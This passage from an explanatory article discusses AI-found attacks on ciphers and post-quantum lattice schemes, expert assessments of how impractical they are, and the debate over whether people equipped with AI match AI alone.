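Green expects AI to find more attacks on public-key cryptography, which includes RSA and digital signatures, than on ciphers like AES. Public-key schemes rest on a few mathematical problems, and he thinks too few people have studied even the older ones to be certain that no good attacks remain. Ciphers like AES are deliberately messy, which makes them harder to analyze. But Anthropic's preliminary work shows that AI can still break weakened versions of such ciphers. Claude found an attack on a version of the LEA cipher with 13 of its 24 rounds. The attack runs in under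 an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier one needed 2⁸⁶ steps.

### Attacks that nobody can run

In late November rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published what it had actually found, including a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new American standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks.

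At the sizes people use, the new algorithm is far worse than the old ones. A group of independent cryptographers estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

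OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is even further from practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the better of the algorithm's two versions does nothing cleverer than try every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The gain factor is therefore no more than 1 on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

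Such results can still change what people do. Anthropic said its finding lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics behind the two standards, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The independent cryptographers expect someone to improve the attack soon, but they don't know whether the improved versions will work against keys of the sizes used in practice. They advise organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the longest keys that are practical, and build systems that let them replace a cipher quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises those who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change is the greater risk.

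AI can strengthen ciphers as well as attack them. Anthropic's other November papers increased confidence in a related, less efficient family of schemes, and Google researchers have used AI to prove that the Signal messaging protocol is secure. If defenders find a weakness before anyone relies on the scheme, as happened with HAWK, the attack never gains practical value. The practical effect of AI on cryptography therefore depends largely on who searches first and whether they disclose what they find.

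### People equipped with AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superhuman ability at a task gives AI much of an advantage over people. They argue that people became powerful through their tools, not better brains, and that AI is another tool. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with unaided people.

They also think many tasks are like forecasting elections, where unavoidable error leaves AI little room to beat trained people. They accept that chess is different, because it rewards fast calculation and a person helped by a chess program can hardly do better than play its moves. But they believe few important tasks resemble chess.

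The argument about error mostly fails for algorithms with exact results. A cryptographic attack either recovers the key or it doesn't, and whether a sorting method is correct doesn't depend on luck. The nearest equivalent of unavoidable error is a proven lower bound. People have come close to that limit in sorting, but they had not in matrix multiplication before October 2026. Experts had also reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the best attack on it.

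Chance matters again when people apply an algorithm to uncertain data. A delivery company might have a method that finds the shortest route exactly, but it can only estimate tomorrow's traffic. If its estimates of travel times are off by 10 per cent, it won't notice the difference between the best route and one within 0.05 per cent of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds for such users even though the algorithm is exact.

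Their point about people equipped with AI fits some of the evidence from July. People chose the targets, kept Claude from giving up and checked its work. Green thinks checking is now the bottleneck, because models are better at producing results that look right than results that are right. People can check that the HAWK attack works by running it, but nobody can run the AES attack.

Critics reply that it would be a strange coincidence if human ability happened to match the limit of what is possible. They add that the comparison with people who use AI matters less once the people contribute little, as in chess. The supervisor of the HAWK search was not a specialist, and it isn't clear how much a better-qualified one would have added. If AI also took over choosing targets and checking results, a team of people with AI would do no better than the AI alone.

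Even if people always contribute something, they don't all have the same AI. Green remarked that he had neither Mythos nor $100,000 to spend. Cryptographers who had to rely on published models were competing with a company that had a better one. Comparing people with AI leaves out that difference. If everyone gets the better model within months, the company's advantage is small in most fields. But in codebreaking, a few months could be enough to read messages that their senders expected to stay secret for decades.
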